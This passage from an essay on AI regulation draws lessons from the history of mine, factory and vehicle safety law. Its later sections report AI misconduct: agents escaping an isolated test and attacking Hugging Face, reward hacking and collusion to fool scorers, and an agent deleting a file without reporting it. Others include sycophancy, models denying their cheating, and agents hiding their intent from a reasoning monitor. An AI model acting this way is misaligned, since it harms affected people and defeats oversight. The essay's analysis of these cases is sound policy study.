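Large coal companies resisted more clearly. In states where the average mine had 36 more workers, the inspection budget was 64 cents lower per miner in 1967 dollars. This was a large difference, since most states spent less than $2 per miner in 1902. Inspecting one big mine may cost less per worker than inspecting several small ones, which could explain part of the difference. But Fishback also found direct evidence of influence. A committee dominated by large operators drafted Colorado's revised law of 1913 and largely wrote the operators' existing practices into it.

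The mine laws were also enforced mainly against miners. Of the 489 prosecutions Pennsylvania brought between 1908 and 1911, 392 were against mine workers and 27 against superintendents. In 1908 West Virginia appointed a mine owner, John Laing, as its chief inspector, and he later headed a coal operators' association.

### The Triangle fire and the New York commission

The fire at the Triangle Waist Company on 25 March 1911 is the best-known disaster to change safety law. The company occupied the top three floors of a ten-storey building. According to the US Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*, workers on the eighth and tenth floors escaped, but those on the ninth found exits illegally locked and doors blocked by machinery. The fire brigade's ladders reached only the seventh floor.

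The law already prohibited the locked exits, so the deaths were largely a failure of enforcement. When the building was planned in 1900, Fishback writes, an official let the architects leave out a required staircase because they promised a fire escape that would reach the ground, but it stopped at the second floor. A state inspector reported the fire escape as inadequate just before the fire, but his department believed it had no authority over fire escapes and passed the report to the city. The city had 47 building inspectors for 50,000 buildings.

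On 5 April more than 100,000 people marched up Fifth Avenue to mourn the victims of the Triangle fire. A new Committee on Safety lobbied the state legislature, whose own building had just had a fire. On 30 June, 97 days after the factory fire, the state created a Factory Investigating Commission that could summon witnesses and question them under oath. Two leading legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, ran it.

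The commission looked well beyond fire safety. In 1911 and 1912 it heard 472 witnesses, and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. Only 41 of the 359 chemical plants they visited had fans to remove poisonous gas and dust. From 1912 to 1914 the legislature passed 13 of the commission's 17 bills, on subjects including ventilation, machine guarding and lifts. Manufacturers then complained that the new code was impractical and would drive factories out of the state. Their supporters passed several bills to weaken it, and the governor vetoed all but one.

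Enforcement remained poor. The state's spending on labour matters quadrupled between 1911 and 1915, but the labour department also had new duties to pay for. In February 1916 the *New York Times* reported that inspectors had found 3,711 violations of the new stairway rules. Only 246 owners had complied, about 7%, and the state had begun two prosecutions.

A high death toll did not guarantee reform. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed more than 350 coal miners, over twice as many people as died at Triangle. When the state's chief mine inspector later asked for stricter rules, the legislature rejected all of his proposals at the operators' request. Fishback's statistical study of coal laws also found no clear effect from large accidents. The Triangle victims were mostly young women, they died in front of a crowd in the country's largest city, and powerful legislators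 took up their cause. Monongah was an isolated mining town in a state where the coal companies had great influence.

### The Locomotive Act of 1865

Parliament could also regulate too strictly and then be slow to correct itself. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Steam traction engines weighed up to fourteen tons and frightened horses, and some had already killed people. But railway and carriage businesses also wanted to hold back a competitor.

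The law applied the same rules to traction engines and light cars. An amendment in 1878 relaxed the flag rule, but somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. Parliament did not free light vehicles from this requirement until 1896, when it also raised their speed limit to fourteen miles an hour.

The Act was probably not the only reason Britain fell behind France and Germany in car making, though critics have long blamed it. Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886, so the Act could have held back cars like his for only about ten of its thirty-one years. The United States had no national law of this kind and also lagged behind France until the early 1900s. In 1913, after seventeen years under looser rules, Britain made about 34,000 motor vehicles, while France made about 45,000.

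But an early lead can last, and a walking attendant would have made a car pointless for most buyers. The Act probably discouraged British inventors in those ten years, but there is no good estimate of how much, and nobody counted the accidents it prevented.

### The same intervals for AI

| | Known hazard to official recommendation | Recommendation to statute | Statute to duties taking effect | Coverage |
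|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2016–2020: 4 years | 2020–2024: 4 years | 2024–2027: over 3 years, if the date holds | Regulated products from August 2028 |
| California, advanced models | 2023–2025: 2 years | June to September 2025: 3 months | September 2025 to January 2026: 3 months | Developers of the most advanced models only |

The starting dates are again debatable. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used in American courts wrongly marked black defendants as likely to reoffend at nearly twice the rate it did white defendants. The European Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in a policy paper in 2020 and published a draft law the next year. For advanced models, the table starts in 2023, when the heads of several leading developers signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. That statement was a warning about the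 future, whereas mill accidents and boiler explosions had already killed people.

The EU's dates have moved since the AI Act became law in 2024:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
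| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National governments approved the postponement in late June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

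The EU had a practical reason for the delay, since developers could hardly follow standards that did not exist. Critics who find the duties too heavy were also dissatisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU only gained time.

The wait will be longer for some systems, because a developer that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This spares firms from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it also gives a developer a reason to release a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make it safer.

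California acted faster but required less. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks and to be able to shut a model down completely. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Experts he had appointed reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The veto delayed legislation by a year, and SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement. As with the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, a weaker bill was easier to pass.

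The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

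Supporters of a single national rule point out that developers sell the same model everywhere. Boiler makers did too, and they complained that state codes differed, but engineers wrote a common code before it replaced the state rules. If Congress had barred state factory laws in 1877 without passing its own, American factory workers might have waited until 1970 for their first inspectors.

### AI progress during the delays

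The EU expects to take about eleven years from a publicised hazard to duties in force, compared with 26 years (1828 to 1854) for fencing high mill shafts in Britain. But mill shafts changed little in that time, whereas AI changed substantially while the EU was still legislating.

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before they could finish the law. By the time AI models were breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, in late 2026, the EU's main duties for high-risk AI systems were still about a year from taking effect.

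The evaluation group METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow nearly fivefold (2^(16/7) ≈ 4.9) during the sixteen-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. Danger does not rise in proportion to task length, but the systems in use in December 2027 may differ greatly from those lawmakers had in mind.

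### Acting before injuries are counted, or waiting

People who want to wait before regulating can point to the Locomotive Act, whose rules for traction engines later applied to cars, which had not been invented when it passed. SB 1047 had a similar weakness. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The law would then no longer have covered equally powerful models, because they would have cost too little to train. Early rules can also burden small firms most, since large developers can more easily afford the lawyers and tests.

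Those who want to act early can reply that changes get harder to make with time. A millowner planning a building in 1833 could have allowed for casings and hooks at little cost. By 1856, owners had miles of shafting in place and an association to defend it. A hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system will find it harder to add a human check than if it had planned for one at the start. They can also argue that if the first serious failure is very large, no smaller accidents will have given warning.

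Waiting for better evidence also assumes that the evidence will arrive. The witnesses of 1841 already agreed on the seven-foot limit, so more consultation would probably have produced the same mistake. The accident reports that revealed the mistake existed only because the 1844 Act required them. The EU's postponement delays both safeguards and incident reports for high-risk systems, so lawmakers will learn little from the extra time.

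## Differences between factory machines and AI systems that limit the comparison

Parliament took from 1844 to 1937 to settle how owners should fence a shaft. It could correct its mistakes over those decades because an unfenced shaft posed the same danger in 1891 as in 1844. The shaft also threatened only the people near it. AI systems differ from factory machines in six ways, which help some of the factory measures and undermine others.

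### One flaw in every copy

In August 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall notice to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists all of them as having the defect. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations.

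Faults in mills were usually local. When the Addisons of Bradford forgot a strap-hook, they created a danger at only one drum. Insurers depend on accidents being independent in this way. Suppose 3,000 machines each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about three claims a year and will almost never get more than ten. Now suppose all 3,000 machines run the same software, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a flaw makes them all crash. The average is still three claims a year, but most years would have none and a year with the flaw would have 3,000, which would bankrupt an insurer that held only enough money for ten.

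Accident reports become more useful because a report about one car can reveal a fault in all of them. Repairs are also much faster. Waymo had updated every car by 17 November, eight weeks after its first known incident on 22 September. By contrast, five years after the 1893 Act, American railways had fitted automatic couplers to only 68% of their cars.

Brookings similarly says that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. That figure is far too high, since a Rhode Island mill was spinning cotton by water power in 1790. Still, each new mill had to buy and install its own machinery, which gave lawmakers some time to respond.

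### Updates and new permissions

Easy updates also make an old inspection less reliable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well in the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

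OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and the withdrawal took about a day.

From 1901, Britain allowed no more than fourteen months between boiler examinations. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, so audits at that interval could miss several versions.

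A system can also become more dangerous without any change to the model. In December 2025 part of Amazon's cloud business had an outage, and press reports said that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had deleted and recreated the system involved. According to The Decoder, Amazon replied that the engineer using Kiro had "broader permissions than expected" and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon said the outage affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China.

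Amazon may be right that access settings were the cause. If so, the case is more useful here, because an inspector who examined only the model would have missed the problem. PC Gamer reports that Amazon then required a colleague to review access to live systems.

Updates and new permissions weaken any approval that covers only one version of an AI system or one set of permissions. They weaken a duty to achieve a result less, because the duty still applies after the system changes. Section 21 of the 1844 Act, for example, applied to a shaft whether the owner put it up before or after the inspector's visit.

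### Victims who never dealt with the deployer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped too. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus that was loading students eight weeks after Waymo had finished its software repair. This time, a person had made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

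The children had no contract with Waymo, whereas workers' compensation relied on the employment contract at almost every step. The worker's wage determined the benefit, the payroll determined the premium, and the employer usually knew who had been hurt. Where wages fell to pay for the benefits, workers at least received the insurance they were paying for. A scheme for people who have no contract with the company would need another way to set payments and another source of money.

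Lawsuits should work better for strangers than they did for millworkers, because a child at a bus stop has no contract like the one that defeated Farwell's claim. The children of Austin also had the school district to report on their behalf, using what it found from the cameras on the buses.

Factory hazards such as boiler explosions also hurt people outside the workforce. Britain's 1897 Act did not cover them, so an injured neighbour still had to sue. The history therefore offers no model for compensating outsiders without proof of fault.

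### Harm that nobody can trace to its cause

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, but a great many people talked to it. Some may have quarrelled with a relative or stopped taking a medicine because the model agreed with them, while others would have done the same anyway.

Suppose a million people use such a model for a week. Normally 2,000 of them would quit a job in anger, and the model's flattery raises this to 2,200. The flattery has caused 200 resignations, but nobody can tell which ones. For any one of the 2,200 people, the chance that the model caused the resignation is 200 ÷ 2,200, or about 9%. A court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 2,200 would lose if they sued. They could win on these figures only if the model had more than doubled the number of resignations.

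This weakens liability and compensation, because both need a known victim and a known cause. It also weakens incident reports, since none of the 2,200 cases looks like an incident. It doesn't affect required tests, because OpenAI could measure how often a model flatters people without finding anyone it has harmed. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add such tests to its release process.

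### How factory law treated slow disease

Industrial disease caused the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. A shaft broke an arm in a second, often in front of witnesses. White lead, which workers handled in paint works and potteries, could poison them over months, and they might fall ill at home or after changing jobs. British law was slower to act on disease than on machinery:

| | Machine injury | Industrial disease |
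|---|---|---|
| First factory safeguards | 1844, fencing in textile mills | 1864, ventilation in potteries, match factories and a few other trades |
| Compulsory reports | 1844, from the mill | 1895, from doctors as well as employers, for lead, phosphorus and arsenic poisoning and anthrax |
| Compensation without proof of fault | 1897 | 1906, for six listed diseases |

Reports from doctors mattered because employers had reason not to report illness themselves. In 1898 a court fined the match company Bryant & May about £25 for failing to report cases of phosphorus poisoning, which destroyed the jawbone. Lead poisoning became easier to track, and reported cases fell from more than 1,000 in 1900 to about 500 in 1910, as the Home Office tightened its special rules for the lead trades.

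The Workmen's Compensation Act 1906 also made it easier to prove what had caused a worker's disease. If a worker had a listed disease and had recently done the type of work listed beside it, the law presumed that the work was the cause unless the certifying surgeon disagreed or the employer proved otherwise. The most recent employer in that trade paid first and could then claim a share from earlier ones, so a worker with lead poisoning no longer had to show which factory had caused it.

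Parliament removed the phosphorus hazard by banning white phosphorus matches, so no one had to trace individual cases of the jaw disease they caused. Doctors had described the disease in the 1840s, and a safer form of phosphorus was available soon afterwards, but Britain did not pass the Act banning the matches until 1908, and it took effect in 1910.

However, the 1906 approach worked best for diseases with a distinctive cause. Few people got lead poisoning without working with lead, but many people who had never worked in a mine had bronchitis. British coal miners with chronic bronchitis and emphysema could not get industrial injury benefit until 1993. Rash decisions and family quarrels, like bronchitis, have many possible causes, so a list of harms presumed to come from AI would either leave out most of these cases or compensate many people whom AI had not affected.

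AI developers have one advantage over the factory doctors, because they can record who used which version and when. If a developer released an update to some users a week before the rest, researchers could compare the two groups to measure the total harm, even if they could not identify the victims. A regulator could then fine the developer or order a change on that basis.

### Losses too large to repair

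In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

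OpenAI could presumably pay for the damage from that attack. But more capable agents could do something similar to a power grid or a hospital network, and the losses could exceed the developer's assets or the limit of any insurance policy. Some steps also can't be undone. Waymo could repair all its cars because it owned them, but a developer that publishes a model for download can't recall the copies.

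A death in a mill was irreversible for the victim and the family, but even a bad boiler explosion affected only one building and its neighbours, and everyone else could learn from it. Britain's fencing law depended on this chance to learn, since Parliament passed two flawed versions before it wrote a better one.

Compensation, lawsuits and accident statistics are weakest against very large losses, since they all begin after somebody has been hurt. This strengthens the case for safeguards before release and for officials with the power to stop a release. But those officials may not know which safeguards are needed, because they will have few or no earlier disasters to learn from.

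### Systems that respond to the check

A wooden casing physically blocks an arm from reaching a shaft, and the shaft turns the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. The casing may rot or someone may remove it, but an inspector can see that, so one good test remains informative for years.

An AI agent can treat the check on its work as another obstacle to its goal. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting how its work is graded.

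Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI security firm launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. In one, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating across the scenarios:

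| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order of the models is uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. He also notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to developers. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Two Google models differ almost eightfold, so a deployer that switches to another model from the same supplier may need to test everything again.

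An AI system that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat often in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

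Both cases used the same model and the same ban on cheating. Anyone who had tested the agents one at a time would have approved them and then been badly surprised by how they behaved as a team.

Catching cheats helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 later cheated too. Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest agent and two after a second warning. However, most agents ignored a single warning once the system had accepted a cheat.

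Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also largely stopped when a new agent took over with only written notes. This suggests that the cheating depended on what the agents had just seen, so a firm might limit it by controlling what agents can read.

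Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's computer systems, so counting only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

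Asking the model afterwards is not reliable either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

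These studies measured agents exploiting the way people grade their work. A model that recognised an inspection and behaved well only until it ended would be even harder to regulate. Both problems make one-off approval and scheduled audits less reliable, and checks during real use more important. Limits on permissions should hold up better, because an agent without access to a bank account can't make a payment however it reasons. But the July escape shows that such limits can fail too.

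### How people in factories responded to checks

People in factories reacted to inspectors and guards, although the machines did not. Workers removed guards that slowed them down, and someone hid a child from the factory inspector Leonard Horner. A new safeguard could also lead people to take more risks. The miner's safety lamp, introduced around 1816, surrounded the flame with wire gauze so that it would not ignite gas. A Commons committee of 1835 counted 447 deaths in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after. Mine owners had used the lamp to work gassier seams, and the coalfield was also growing, so the lamp may still have made any given seam safer.

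The closest factory parallel to reward hacking concerned working hours. From 1848 the law limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some owners kept their mills running for up to fifteen hours and moved these workers on and off in shifting groups, called relays. An inspector who found a woman at a loom at eight in the evening could not tell how long she had worked that day. In 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that relays were legal.

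Parliament responded that year by fixing the period of work, normally from six in the morning to six in the evening. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at eight in the evening now had evidence of an offence, whatever the mill's records showed. The rule became much harder to evade because inspectors no longer had to reconstruct each worker's day. Checks on an AI agent can similarly be based on which files and accounts have changed, without relying on the agent's report.

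The parallel is incomplete because a court could fine a millowner, who would then have a reason to comply, but no court can fine a model. Its developer can train it to cheat less, but that training can go wrong. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised agents whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. The agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat.

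### One mechanism each from aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Industries whose accidents are rarer and larger than a mill's may offer better precedents for AI rules. Aviation's most useful mechanism is the independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the regulator that approves aircraft, and it can't fine anyone or make rules. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what happened.

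The NTSB is already using this approach on the Austin school buses, with Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation, although nobody crashed. Investigating near misses is essential for very large risks, because the first full accident may do unacceptable harm. But a dangerous model may give no warning, which would leave investigators with nothing to examine before that accident.

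Companies now usually test a new drug in stages before selling it, first on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, then on up to a few thousand. Congress began requiring drug makers to submit evidence of safety before sale in 1938, the year after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans.

Staged testing is good at finding common harms but often misses rare ones. If a harm affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3 ÷ n. So after a trial of 3,000 people with no cases, the harm might still affect one person in 1,000. At that rate, a harm from a chatbot with 100 million users would affect 100,000 people. A staged release could have given OpenAI more time to notice GPT-4o's flattery, but it would provide little information about the risk of a one-in-a-million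 catastrophe. A chatbot may also change after approval, whereas a drug keeps the same formula.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for dealing with very large losses, because its engineers could not wait to learn from a series of meltdowns. American rules require a reactor's main safety systems to work even if any single component fails. Suppose each of two emergency pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. The chance of losing both is one in a million if the failures are independent, but it may be close to one in 1,000 if the same fault can stop both.

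At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealant around some electrical cables. The cables for several backup systems ran close together, so one fire disabled many of them. Operators managed to cool the reactor by other means, and the regulator later required plants to separate such cables.

A developer that uses one AI model to supervise another faces the same risk, particularly if it trained both in similar ways. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment caught nearly every cheat, but related models might share a blind spot, and then the second check would add little. A payment limit that the bank enforces is a better backup for an AI agent, because a flaw in the model would not disable the limit.
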